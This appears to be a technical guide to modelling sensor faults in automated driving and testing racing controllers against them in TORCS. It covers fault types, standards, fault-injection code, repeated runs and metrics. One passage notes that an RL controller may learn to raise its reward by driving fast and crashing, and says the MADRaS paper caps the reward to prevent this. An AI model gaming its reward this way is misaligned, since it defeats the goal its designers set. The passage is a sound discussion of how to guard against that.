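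The droplets also send back echoes, which appear as a cloud of false points within a few metres of the car. Spray, dust and exhaust gas can also create false points, usually for a shorter time.

*Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* distinguishes raindrops in the air, which weaken the lidar signal, from drops on the sensor cover, which deflect or block it. Evidence conflicts on how rain changes the point cloud. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* cites road measurements in which denser rain and fog meant fewer and weaker points. Smith and colleagues also recorded weaker echoes in heavy rain, but their target returned more points, possibly because water on its surface scattered the light. Their targets were highly reflective, so an ordinary car may behave differently. Still, a simulated rain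 fault that only deletes points is probably too simple.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that snowflakes made up between 0.7% and 28% of the points in a scan in one dataset, with an average of 9%. Five car detectors did better as the snow got heavier. The falling snow still hurt detection, since filtering out the flakes improved the scores, but the cars in the heavy-snow scans had more points on them. Yang and Bos suspect this is because settled snow made the cars bigger and less mirror-like.

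Like fog, a dirty cover weakens the pulse on the way out and on the way back, but it does so by the same amount at every distance. If a film of dirt lets half the light through, a quarter of the signal survives. The echo from a large surface falls with the square of distance, so the maximum range halves. According to *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor*, ice, insects and spray from other vehicles can also form layers on the cover, and ultraviolet light is one cause of slow ageing. Park, Cho and colleagues (2023) found in *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* that sunlight, the target's reflectivity and a contaminated cover can all degrade an automotive lidar's performance. They also point out that no standard lidar test exists, partly because conditions such as fog are so hard to reproduce.

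Hardware faults leave more regular patterns. Yang and Bos describe a lidar with 64 beams about half a degree apart, which puts neighbouring beams 0.45 m apart in height at a distance of 50 m. If one beam fails, the gap doubles to 0.9 m, enough to miss a tyre lying on the road. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) explains that rotating lidars can also freeze or wear out in extreme cold. Even a working lidar can return no point if a mirror-like surface reflects the whole pulse away from it.

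### Radar

Weather affects radar less, but heavy rain can still hide a target. When rain at the UK site exceeded 100 mm an hour, with some hail, the echo from a target 175 m away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its power, and the target almost disappeared. Over that day, the echo weakened by roughly 0.16 decibels for each millimetre per hour of rain, so rain of 25 mm an hour would weaken it by about 4 decibels at that distance.

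Fog caused a slower fault, in which the radar signal kept falling for hours while visibility stayed uniformly low. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water building up on the sensor and the targets. Slush or mud on a radar cover weakens the signal in a similar way. Because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, a layer that weakens the echo by 20 decibels over the round trip cuts the maximum range by a factor of about 3.2.

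Reflections cause false objects, and Matos and colleagues expect interference between cars to become a problem too as more vehicles transmit in the same frequency band.

### Position, mounting and time

A satellite receiver uses each signal's travel time to compute its distance from the satellite, so a timing error of 10 nanoseconds becomes a distance error of 3 m. The receiver's cheap crystal clock and small uncertainties in the satellites' orbits also add to the distance error. A signal that reflects off a building and travels an extra 30 m makes the satellite seem 30 m further away. When the car passes a gap between buildings and the direct signal returns, the computed position can jump.

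Drift builds up when a car has to work out its position from its own measured motion, as it does in a tunnel. If the accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the position error is half that excess times the square of the elapsed time, or 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute.

Vibration and heat can shift any sensor on its mount. If a sensor turns sideways by one degree, an object 50 m away appears 0.9 m to the side of its true position. At 100 m the error is 1.7 m, nearly half a lane, so a car in the next lane may appear to be partly in the path ahead.

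Clock errors matter most when a system combines sensors. Suppose the lidar data are 50 milliseconds older than the camera image. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, the two sensors' measurements of a parked car's position will differ by 1 m, and those of an oncoming car at the same speed will differ by 2 m. Neither sensor is faulty, and an engineer who inspected each recording separately would find nothing wrong.

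### How often these faults occur

Public data on sensor failures is scarce. Ceccarelli and Secci followed a standard engineering method that normally ranks each fault by its probability and consequences, but they had to skip the ranking because they had no reference data for credible ratings.

Weather records are a partial substitute. The UK site had 206 hours with visibility below 1,000 m and 1,062 hours of rain, roughly 1% and 5% of the test period. These figures show how often the weather could have degraded a sensor at one place in England, and they would be very different in a desert or on a mountain pass.

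The Tesla investigation doesn't provide a rate either. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it covers about 3.2 million vehicles, but nobody outside the company knows how often those vehicles' cameras were degraded without a crash. There seem to be no public fleet-wide counts of frozen frames, missing lidar beams, blocked radars, shifted mounts or clock errors. There is also little long-term data on solid-state lidar, which should last longer because it has no moving parts. A tester can therefore measure how badly a controller copes with a fault, but often cannot tell how much that fault adds to the risk of driving.

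### Broken parts and working parts at their limits

Safety engineers divide sensor faults between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic parts that malfunction. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed.

ISO 26262 covers failures such as an image processor that stops responding. Engineers rate the resulting hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where that harm could occur, and how easily the driver could keep control. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop and check the parts involved.

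ISO 21448 covers glare in a working camera. The crashes in the Tesla investigation appear to fall under this standard too, since NHTSA is asking about glare, fog and airborne dust, which it calls relatively common, and not about broken cameras. Under the standard, engineers look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that can set off events that lead to dangerous behaviour.

A weather label alone isn't enough to show that something is a triggering condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) treats rain and long distance as potential triggering conditions for a lidar detector, but doesn't claim to show that they lead to dangerous behaviour. Its rain scenes are those whose descriptions contain the word "rain", so a downpour and a wet road can get the same label.

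Some faults fall under both standards. If a lens heater burns out and the lens mists over, the heater has malfunctioned, but the image looks the same as one from a working camera that has no heater. The tester can inject the same misted image for both cases. The safety arguments differ, because one depends on how often heaters fail and the other on how often drivers encounter cold, damp air.

### Writing a fault model

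A fault model should be complete enough for another tester to reproduce the fault without asking questions. It needs seven entries:

- **Type:** the physical cause and the change it makes to the data.
- **Severity:** a numbered scale, with a unit.
- **Onset:** how quickly the fault appears, and where on the route.
- **Duration:** how long it lasts, including any recovery time.
- **Persistence:** how the error at one moment relates to the error at the next.
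- **Sensors affected together:** everything that shares the same cause.
- **Plausibility:** whether the corrupted reading could pass for a normal one.

Severity is the hardest entry to get right, because the obvious scale, the weather itself, is a poor measure of how badly a sensor is degraded. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) recorded lidar under sprinklers set to 10, 25 and 50 mm of rain an hour, but the heaviest rain covers only 28 m of the track, while a real downpour can fill the lidar's whole range. Rain rate also doesn't account for drops on the window, which did as much damage in the light rain at the UK site as the heavy rain did. It is hard to measure too. Even with five instruments, the rain rate at that site was uncertain by up to about 20 mm an hour.

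It is usually better to measure severity in the sensor data, such as the share of pixels covered, the loss of sharpness or the share of lidar points lost. The tester can then record separately what weather might produce that level. Injecting the fault into an otherwise identical drive avoids the problem Yang and Bos found, where heavier snow came with cars that were easier to detect.

At the UK site, all three sensor types took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped, so a test case for rain should keep the fault active for a while after the rain ends.

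The next table gives two fully worked examples of faults, for a car travelling at 20 m/s. The severity levels are starting values, to be adjusted once recordings from the actual sensor are available.

| Entry | Low sun on a front camera | Frozen lidar frame |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Sunlight overexposes a patch of the image, adds flare spots and lowers contrast elsewhere. ISO 21448. | A software or network fault makes the system deliver the last scan again and again. ISO 26262. |
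| Severity | Overexposed share of the image: 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%. | Scans repeated, at 10 a second: 1, 3, 5, 10, 20. The car covers 2, 6, 10, 20 and 40 m. |
| Onset | Within a frame or two at a tunnel exit or the top of a hill; over minutes towards sunset. | Immediate. Start it at the entry to a bend and again just before a car ahead brakes. |
| Duration | Minutes on a straight road. In a bend of 270 m radius the car turns 4.2 degrees a second, so glare that spans 20 degrees lasts about 5 seconds. | From 0.1 seconds to the rest of the drive. Include the sudden jump when fresh scans return. |
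| Persistence | Very high. The patch keeps its compass direction, so it slides across the image as the car turns. | Total. The data do not change, so the error grows as the car moves. |
| Sensors affected together | All forward-facing cameras, perhaps the lidar, and the driver's eyes. | Anything that shares the lidar's computer or network. In the simplest case, the lidar alone. |
| Plausibility | The white patch is obvious. A car hidden inside it is not, and flare spots can look like lights. | Each scan looks perfect. Only a comparison with earlier scans or with the car's own motion exposes the fault. |

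The low-sun column includes the driver because handing control to the driver is a common fallback. A driver facing the same sun may see little more than the camera does, so a test that assumes a prompt, competent takeover will be too optimistic. The tester should repeat the drive with the sun behind the car to isolate the effect of the glare.

The danger of a frozen lidar scan depends on the traffic. If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed, its distance doesn't change and the old scan remains correct. Once that car brakes, the scan shows a safe gap that no longer exists. A parked car is more dangerous from the start, because the frozen scan keeps showing it at its old distance while the actual distance shrinks by 2 m per scan.

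The tester should also run the freeze with two kinds of timestamp. A simple check on the age of the data will catch the freeze if the repeated scan keeps its original time, but will miss it if the software stamps each copy with the current time. The copies can still be detected because they lack the small random variations found between real scans. For example, on a calm, dry day, one fixed target at the UK site returned about 1,160 points per measurement, with a standard deviation of 40.

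### When a missing reading looks normal

Software often has to substitute a number for a missing reading, and zero is a common choice. For a sensor that measures distance from the lane centre, zero means the car is perfectly centred.

In the earlier steering example, suppose the front wheels are misaligned by 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees. With a working sensor, the controller corrects for this and the car settles 5 cm from the centre. If the offset reading drops out and the software substitutes zero, the controller still keeps the car almost parallel to the lane but never steers it back to the centre. The car drifts sideways at about 6 cm a second and crosses the line after 15 seconds, while the log still shows it in the centre of the lane.

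When a sensor reading is missing, leaving an obvious gap is safer than filling it in, because the controller can respond by slowing down or relying on another sensor, for example. If the gap is filled with an absurd value, such as an offset of 999 m, a range check can at least catch it. Repeating the last good value is risky because it produces the same output as a frozen sensor.

A missing lidar echo may mean an empty road, thick fog, a mirror-like surface or a dead beam. If the software records all of these as "nothing within range", a fault looks the same as a clear road. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that if heavy rain cuts a camera's range from 100 m to 20 m, the vehicle must not infer that the road beyond 20 m is empty.

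Every dropout test is worth running twice, once with the reading marked as missing and once with a plausible value in its place. Any difference in the results is the benefit of marking the reading as missing.

### Standard corruption sets

Researchers usually borrow fault models from published sets of corruptions instead of writing their own. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) names three such sets, ImageNet-C, Robo3D and RoboBEV. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ordinary photographs, including noise, blur, fog, frost and heavy compression, each at five levels. Robo3D covers lidar, with corruptions that include fog, snow, wet ground and missing beams. RoboBEV covers the ring of cameras around a car and includes lost frames and cameras that cut out completely. A fourth set, MSC-Bench,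 combines camera and lidar corruptions in 16 ways, according to Lee.

Tao and colleagues built their own set of eight camera faults and five lidar faults for CARLA. The camera faults include mud, flare, low light and colour shift, and the lidar faults include a blocked wedge of the view and dust-like false points. Each fault comes with a map that gives every pixel a damage value from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). Unlike a single severity level, the map shows where the damage is. The overall severity is the average of the map, which can mislead. Mud that completely hides a tenth of the image and haze that damages every pixel by a tenth both have a severity of 10%, but only the mud can hide a pedestrian completely.

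ImageNet-C, Robo3D, RoboBEV and the CARLA set show how a single frame looks much better than they show how a fault develops. None of them includes a frozen frame with a fresh timestamp, a clock error between sensors or a mount that slips during the drive, and none covers radar or satellite positioning. Tao and colleagues caution that their set is not a complete model of real sensor failures.

A tester can still use these corruptions for the "type" entry and supply the rest of the fault model separately. For raindrops on a lens, that means keeping the same drops in place from frame to frame, letting them run or merge slowly, and leaving some behind after the rain stops. If the software draws a new pattern for every frame, the errors are closer to independent noise, and the car's inertia will average out much of their effect.

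## Setting up a sensor-fault test in TORCS

TORCS is a good simulator for trying a first fault model because it can give the controller a few dozen numbers that describe the road, and a tester can corrupt any of them with a few lines of code. It is harder to make sure that a change in the driving comes from the injected fault and not from the test set-up.

### TORCS and its competition server

TORCS is free and still maintained. Version 1.3.10 came out on 1 October 2026, six months after 1.3.9. The project rewrote the driver-writing tutorial in its *Documentation* for the new version.

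Much of the research uses older versions of TORCS because it depends on an add-on called the Simulated Car Racing (SCR) server. Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi built the server for a series of competitions between programmed drivers. Their paper, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), describes it and gives instructions for TORCS 1.3.4. A public copy of the code, *torcs 1.3.7*, already contains the SCR patch and adds a way to send the game's camera image to another program.

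According to TORCS's *Changelog*, version 1.3.8 reworked the contact between car and road and added a model of tyre temperature and wear. The same controller may therefore drive differently in 1.3.7 and 1.3.8, so severity curves from the two versions are not comparable.

In plain TORCS, a driver is a module inside the game. It can look up the shape of the whole track and the position of every car, so it could bypass a sensor fault by reading the true values. The SCR server prevents this by running the driver as a separate program that receives only a fixed list of readings over a network connection.

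The server sends these readings every 20 ms of simulated time, then waits 10 ms of real time for an action. If no action arrives, the server repeats the last one and the race continues. A network that needs 25 ms for each decision therefore introduces a fault of its own, because the car will follow old commands even if every sensor is perfect. Unread messages can also queue up, so the controller acts on increasingly old readings.

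Because the deadline is in real time, the same network may meet it on one computer and miss it on another. The start option `-t` sets a longer wait. With a wait of one second, the simulation pauses until the controller answers, and the only delays are the ones the tester injects. If the controller's own computing time matters, the tester can add it back as an injected delay. The manual gives the unit of `-t` as nanoseconds, which is worth checking by deliberately delaying one answer, since confusing nanoseconds with microseconds would change the wait a thousandfold.

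### Readings and commands

These are the inputs that matter most for a sensor test:

| Reading | Values | Meaning | Built-in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `track` | 19 | Distance to the track edge, up to 200 m, every 10 degrees from −90 to +90 | 10% |
| `opponents` | 36 | Distance to the nearest car in each 10-degree sector around the car, up to 200 m | 2% |
| `focus` | 5 | Distance to the track edge in five directions one degree apart, up to 200 m | 1% |
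| `angle` | 1 | Angle between the car and the track, in radians | None |
| `trackPos` | 1 | Position across the track: 0 at the centre, +1 at the left edge, −1 at the right | None |
| `speedX`, `speedY`, `speedZ` | 3 | Forward, sideways and vertical speed, in km/h | None |
| `rpm` | 1 | Engine speed | None |
| `wheelSpinVel` | 4 | Rotation speed of each wheel, in radians per second | None |
| Camera image | Optional | The current game picture, in patched versions only | None |

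The server also reports the gear, fuel, damage, lap times, race position, height above the track and distance travelled. One reading, `distFromStart`, gives the car's distance along the track from the start line. A controller trained on one track can use it to memorise where the bends are, and faults in the range finders will then look milder than they would on an unfamiliar track. Removing `distFromStart` from the controller's inputs, or testing on a new track, avoids this problem.

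`trackPos` measures position across the track relative to the track's width. On a track 12 m wide, a value of 0.1 is 0.6 m from the centre, and the 0.5 m bias from the worked steering example is 0.083.

The opponent sensors measure in a straight line and ignore the track edges. In a hairpin, a car on the far side of the bend can therefore appear as close as a car on the same stretch of road. A tester who sees a controller brake for such a car should check whether it also brakes in the run without the fault before attributing the braking to the fault.

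When the car leaves the track, the range finders typically return −1, so the controller loses all 19 edge distances just when it needs to get back. `angle` and `trackPos` still work. Many networks receive distances divided by 200, which turns −1 into −0.005, almost the same reading as 0, when the track edge is touching the car in every direction. The focus sensors also return −1 if the controller uses them more than once in a second of simulated time, so a −1 from them is often normal.

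This makes −1 an awkward stand-in for a missing reading. A controller that received −1 in training only when the car was off the track may respond to a dropout by steering hard towards the centre. That reaction is a weakness, but it is little evidence of how the controller would handle a reading clearly marked as missing.

The controller replies with these commands:

- `steering`, from −1 (full right) to +1 (full left), where 1 is 0.367 radians or 21 degrees
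- `accel`, `brake` and `clutch`, each from 0 to 1
- `gear`, from −1 (reverse) to 6
- `focus`, the direction of the focus sensors, from −90 to +90 degrees
- `meta`, which restarts the race when set to 1

The 0.01 radians of steering in the earlier example corresponds to a `steering` command of 0.027, so a log needs at least three decimal places.

### The built-in noise switch

Starting TORCS with `-noisy` adds normally distributed noise to the range finders, drawn afresh for every reading. The manual gives its standard deviation as 10%, 2% or 1% of "sensors range", which has two possible meanings. If the range is the 200 m limit, the track sensors have an error of 20 m at every distance. If it is the distance being measured, the error is 10% of each reading. For an edge or a car 6 m away, the difference is large:

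| Sensor | Share of the 200 m limit | Share of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Track | 20 m | 0.6 m |
| Opponents | 4 m | 0.12 m |
| Focus | 2 m | 0.06 m |

Under the first meaning, 38% of the readings for an edge 6 m away would be negative, and the sensor would be useless for keeping the car on the track. The server's source code (`scr_server.cpp`) uses the second meaning. It multiplies each reading by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.02 or 0.01. Several modified copies of the server exist, so a tester should check that the copy in use does the same. If it does, a few hundred readings from one track sensor, taken with the car standing still and noise switched on, should have a standard deviation of about a tenth of their mean.

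The noise is therefore smallest close to the edge, where precision matters most. It is also independent from one reading to the next, which is the kind of error the car averages out best. If the controller in the steering example took its offset from a single sideways range finder reading about 6 m, noise of 0.6 m would make the car wander by only about 7 cm.

The switch also has no effect on a controller that doesn't use the range finders. One example comes from PROPEL, a method for learning driving programs in TORCS that Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) present in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*. PROPEL had 29 sensors available, but the accelerator program it found uses only `trackPos` and `rpm`. On its own, that program would give the same output for the same car state with the switch on or off. This wouldn't show that the program tolerates sensor noise, because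 it doesn't read the noisy sensors.

### A program for the other faults

The switch cannot produce a bias, a freeze, a delay or a dropout, but the tester can add these faults with a small program between the server and the controller. The server normally listens on a port between 3001 and 3010. The program connects to that port as if it were the controller, and the controller connects to the program on another port. Neither the game nor the controller needs any changes.

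```
pass the opening messages between controller and server
tick = 0
start = none

for each sensor message from the server:
    true = parse(message)
    history[tick] = true
    seen = copy of true

    if start is none and true.distRaced >= onset:
        start = tick

    if start is set and tick < start + duration:
        for each name in affected_sensors:
            choose the fault type:
              bias:    seen[name] = true[name] + size
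              freeze:  seen[name] = history[start][name]
              delay:   seen[name] = history[tick - lag][name]
              drop:    with probability p,
                       seen[name] = previous_seen[name]
              blank:   seen[name] = substitute

    send seen to the controller and wait for its command
    log tick, true, seen, command and reply time
    send the command to the server
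    previous_seen = seen
    tick = tick + 1
```

The fault starts at a set distance rather than a set time, so it begins at the same bend even if the car arrives there later than in the previous run. The random draws for dropouts should come from a generator with its own recorded seed, so that the tester can repeat the same dropouts.

*Clinet to commu with TORCS server* (Edwards, 2017) provides a Python library that handles the connection, so the user only has to write a `drive()` function. The simplest way to test a Python controller is to corrupt the sensor readings at the start of that function. Corrupting them in a separate program takes more work, but it allows controllers written in different languages to be tested in exactly the same way.

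The entries of the fault model translate fairly directly to TORCS. The frozen lidar scan described earlier affects the `track` and `opponents` sensors. A lidar that scans 10 times a second produces one scan every five ticks, so a freeze of five scans lasts 25 ticks. TORCS refreshes its range finders at every tick, so a fair baseline would hold each reading for five ticks in the clean run too. The nearest thing to a timestamp in the message is `curLapTime`. A test can freeze it along with the distances to imitate old data with its original time, or leave it running to imitate old data with a fresh time.

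A misaligned sensor is even easier to simulate. The controller's opening message sets the angles of the 19 track sensors for the whole race. If the program adds one degree to each angle in that message, the server measures real distances in directions that are one degree off, as a sensor knocked out of place would. Shifting the 19 readings by one place instead would imitate a 10-degree rotation, which is too coarse for most mounting faults.

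Camera faults need a second program because *torcs 1.3.7* sends the image through shared memory, a block of memory that two programs can both use, and not through the SCR messages. A fault that affects the camera and the range finders together has to start in both at the same tick. Otherwise the test will include an accidental timing error between the sensors.

The tester can first check the fault program on a case with a known answer. If `trackPos` has a 0.5 m bias, a car using the steering rule from the worked example, converted to TORCS units, should settle 0.5 m from its usual line on a long straight. If it settles anywhere else, the fault program or the unit conversion is probably wrong. A common mistake is getting the sign of `angle` wrong.

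### Baseline, settings and log

Three kinds of run without the planned fault make the later results easier to interpret. The first connects the controller directly to the server, and the second connects it through the fault program with every fault switched off. Any difference between the two comes from the program, most likely from added delay. In the third, the program blanks the sensor under test throughout. If the car drives just as well without that sensor, a small effect in the fault test only shows that the controller does not rely on it.

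Practice mode, which allows only one car, is the best place to start. Quick Race mode adds opponents, which should use the same car model as the SCR driver, `car1-trb1`. The option `-r`, followed by a race configuration file, runs the race without graphics. This suits long test series but not camera tests, which need rendered images.

Three more options control what else can change or end a run:

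- `-nofuel` stops fuel consumption. Without it, the car gets lighter as it drives, so a fault on lap 10 meets a slightly different car from the same fault on lap 1.
- `-nodamage` turns off damage, which otherwise makes the car perform worse and can remove it from the race. This is useful for long training runs. In a short fault test, damage is a handy record of collisions, so it is better to leave it on and start each run with a fresh car.
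- `-nolaptime` removes the limit on lap time. A degraded controller may drive slowly but safely, and the limit would end its run as if it had failed. The tester then needs a limit of some other kind, such as three times the clean lap time, or a car stuck against a wall will never finish.

Since version 1.3.6, the race configuration file can also set the rates of fuel use and damage to between zero and five times normal. Version 1.3.8 added a similar factor for tyre wear, and setting it to zero switches the wear model off.

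A useful log has one part for each run and another for each tick. For the run, the tester records:

- the TORCS version and patch, the track, the car, all start options and the exact version of the controller
- the complete fault model, including the random seed
- the lap time, the distance at which the car first left the track, the time it spent off the track, the damage and the reason the run ended

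For each tick, the log must record the true readings, the readings the controller received, the command and the time the controller took to reply. Scores must come from the true readings, because with a biased `trackPos` a car can be off the track while the controller's input shows it on the track.

### How many times to repeat each run

Running the same test twice may give different results. In SCR tests, the real-time deadline is one likely cause, since a busy computer can make the controller reply late in one run and not in the next. A tester can check this by repeating the clean run ten times with the normal wait for replies and ten times with a long one. If the car's path varies between runs only with the normal wait, late replies are the cause.

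In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured the problem in two road-driving simulators. In CARLA, they ran 128 short scenarios ten times each with the same trained network, whose randomness they had controlled. In 40 of the scenarios (31.3%), the count of at least one type of infraction changed between runs, and twelve scenarios produced three or more different results. They found no such variation in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator built for reinforcement learning.

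In one CARLA scenario, the car met another car at a four-way junction. In some runs it got through safely, in others it hit the other car, and in others the two blocked each other. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that the simulator caused small differences in the vehicles' positions, which led to these different outcomes. Results in another scenario varied because of a software bug. The bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, and CARLA counted anywhere from zero to five collisions for it.

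The 31.3% includes not only tests that switch between pass and fail, but also scenarios that fail every time in different ways, such as when the car runs one red light in some runs and two in others. But ten runs can miss rare variation. If a scenario turns out differently in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will all look the same.

The number of repeats depends on the size of the effect the tester wants to detect. The following figures are for a crash rate, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

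| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Tell a crash rate of 10% from one of 50% | About 20 at each severity level |
| Tell a crash rate of 10% from one of 30% | About 62 at each severity level |
| Show that the crash rate is below 10%, if no run crashes | 29 |
| Show that the crash rate is below 1%, if no run crashes | About 300 |

The last two rows use 95% confidence. Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence of safety because they are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%. For lap times, a rough rule is 16 × (s/d)² runs at each level, where s is the standard deviation of the clean lap times and d is the smallest difference worth detecting.

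Ten clean runs are therefore enough to see whether the results vary, but about 60 runs at each severity level is a better target for a severity curve. Testing five fault types at six severity levels then takes 1,800 runs. Without graphics, TORCS can run at 20 times normal speed or more, so a two-minute lap takes about 6 seconds and the whole series about 3 hours. Each tick lasts 1 ms at 20 times normal speed, so a network that needs 5 ms for each decision limits the simulation to four times normal speed and lengthens the series to 15 hours.

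Clean and faulty runs should alternate so that a change in the computer's workload affects both equally. Starting the fault at several places on the track also helps, because sixty runs at one bend give a good estimate of the crash rate there but may not predict the rate at other bends.

### TORCS, a commercial racing game or CARLA

TORCS is the best choice when the fault affects a simple reading, such as distance, speed or position, and the tester needs many runs. It also models a car near the limit of its grip, where there is little room to correct a mistake. It can support camera-based driving too. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (Bári and Palkovics, 2025) trained a network to race from TORCS images alone, using 32 copies of the simulator in parallel for up to ten days.

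TORCS is a poor choice for testing bad weather or town driving. *torcs 1.3.7* still lists weather, changing daylight and a traffic simulator as possible future features. Speed Dreams, a racing simulator derived from TORCS, offers weather on all its tracks, so it may be enough for a tester who wants rain but not pedestrians.

A commercial racing game can offer more realistic cars and images than TORCS. Bári and Palkovics cite a project that trained controllers in Gran Turismo Sport to beat the best times of more than 50,000 human drivers. But the code is closed, and a tester usually can't see how the game computes its readings, run it faster than real time or keep an old version after an update. The tester may also need the publisher's help to get any readings besides the picture. Such a game is most useful for checking whether a weakness found in TORCS also appears when the car is simulated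 differently.

CARLA is the better choice when the fault affects a camera image or a lidar point cloud, or when the danger comes from traffic, pedestrians or red lights. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists simulated cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and an inertial unit, so a tester can corrupt the kinds of data a road car uses. Each run needs more computing than a TORCS lap, and the results of Osikowicz and colleagues suggest that running each scenario once is not enough. If the test needs traffic but not realistic images, MetaDrive needs less computing than CARLA and, in their experiments, gave the same result every time.

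## Measuring how racing controllers worsen as their sensors do

A tester can use a fault program and a log to plot a severity curve, which shows how severe a fault must be for driving to start to worsen and for it to fail.

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a network that beat the fastest human lap in the commercial racing game, then delayed its decisions by fixed amounts. Without added delay, its lap took 75.9 seconds.

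| Added delay | Time lost per lap | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 ms | Almost none | Close to normal |
| 50 ms | 0.3 s | Strays from the best line |
| 100 ms | 1.4 s | Brakes too late for the sharpest bend and hits the wall |
| 150 ms | Over 6 s | Often hits the edge of the track |

At 100 milliseconds the car hits a wall, but its lap time increases by less than 2%, so a tester who plotted only lap times would probably miss this first collision.

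### From one fault to pairs of faults

The tester first runs the controller without faults, then introduces one fault and varies only its severity. Doubling the severity at each step (a bias of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 m, for example) quickly finds roughly where the controller fails. Testing more levels around that point shows whether it fails gradually or all at once. If the controller still works at the highest severity tested, the results give only a lower limit on what it tolerates.

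Repeated runs help only if something differs between them. For a 2010 racing competition, Seo, Park and colleagues, in *Designing Robust Robotic Car Controllers based on Artificial Neural Network*, ran four versions of a TORCS controller five times on each of three tracks. In 58 of the 60 runs, time and damage matched the other runs with the same version and track, so most of the repeats added no information. A tester can avoid this by changing the random seed for each run when the fault is random noise or dropouts, or by varying where the fault begins when it is a fixed bias.

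Pairs of faults are tested last because they need many more runs than single faults. Five faults make ten pairs, and testing each pair at all 36 combinations of six severity levels, with 60 runs per combination, takes 21,600 runs, or 36 hours at 6 seconds a run. Using only two levels of each fault, one harmless and one that causes occasional crashes, reduces this to 2,400 runs and 4 hours.

If two faults act independently, the completion rate with both can be estimated from the single-fault curves. A car that completes 90% of runs with one fault and 80% with the other should complete about 72% with both. A much lower figure suggests that the controller was using one sensor to make up for the other. For example, a network might tolerate a biased `trackPos` because the range finders still show the track edges, but crash when both are wrong.

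### Choosing what to measure

No single measure works along the whole curve:

| Measure | Most useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the first crash | Severe faults, when few runs finish a lap | Depends on where the first difficult bend is |
| Share of laps completed | The region where crashes begin | Ignores scrapes and near misses |
| Lap time | Mild faults | Has no value for a lap that ends in a crash |
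| Time off the track | Faults that make the car run wide | Can be short if the car crashes immediately |
| Damage | Collisions | Doesn't register a harmless trip across the grass |
| Steering variation (standard deviation of the steering command) | Noise that reaches the controls | Is zero if the steering freezes |

Completing several laps in a row is a stricter test than completing one. In *RoboRacer Arena*, Clement, Poks and Bartocci (2026) ran a tenth-scale car for ten consecutive laps. A controller with a 5% chance of crashing on each lap would finish all ten only 60% of the time.

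Average lap times can hide crashes when they include only completed laps. Suppose five of ten runs take 58 seconds and five take 64, for a mean of 61. If a worse sensor fault makes the five slower runs crash, the mean falls to 58 seconds and the controller appears to have improved.

Ranking controllers by lap time can favour one that crashes. On the Aalborg track, the basic controller built by Seo and colleagues finished five laps in 446.11 seconds with 2,582 damage points, while the version with all their safety measures took 451.65 seconds and had no damage.

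Average reward has a similar problem. If the reward is mostly speed, a car that accelerates hard and crashes after 300 m may earn more per time step than one that finishes the lap. Adding up the reward over the whole run penalises early crashes, but nine perfect runs and one immediate crash can still have the same average total as ten runs that are all 10% slower. A controller may even learn during training to raise its total reward by driving fast and crashing. *MADRaS* (2020), a paper on a TORCS-based simulator, caps the reward for progress at a target speed to prevent this.

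The simplest remedy is to report failures alongside the averages. *MADRaS* reports the fraction of the lap covered, the average speed and the rate of completed laps, usually over at least 100 runs. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a study of a small racing car that learns on the track, lists lap times with the number of boundary violations before the car completes 20 clean laps.

### Blanked sensors: a network against a short program

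In 2018, Verma and colleagues compared a neural network with a short, readable program in TORCS as two sensors dropped out. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, with 29 sensor readings as input, then searched for a program that imitated it. In each round of the search, the current program drove a lap, the network supplied the command it would have given in each situation, and the search adjusted the program to match those commands more closely.

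The sensor test randomly blanked the engine speed (`rpm`) and track position (`trackPos`), so that each sensor returned either the correct reading or a "null" value. The test used these two sensors because the programs depended on them.

| | First track (CG-Speedway-1): network | First track: program | Second track (Aalborg): network | Second track: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lap time | 54.27 s | 61.56 s | 109.66 s | 158.87 s |
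| Steering variation | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Distance before crashing, 50% blanked | 21 m | 1,976 m | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Distance before crashing, 90% blanked | 17 m | 200 m | 20 m | 287 m |

At 50% blanking, the program drove 94 times as far as the network on the first track and 21 times as far on the second. However, its clean lap was 13% slower than the network's on the first track and 45% slower on the second, and it still crashed at both blanking levels.

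Even with perfect sensors, the network's steering had a standard deviation of 0.90 on TORCS's scale of −1 to +1, where the maximum possible is 1. It therefore spent much of the lap near full lock, swinging from one side to the other. In a separate test with working sensors, it also crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the program finished on every one. The network's sharp decline when sensors were blanked may therefore reflect a general weakness as well as a specific sensitivity to missing readings.

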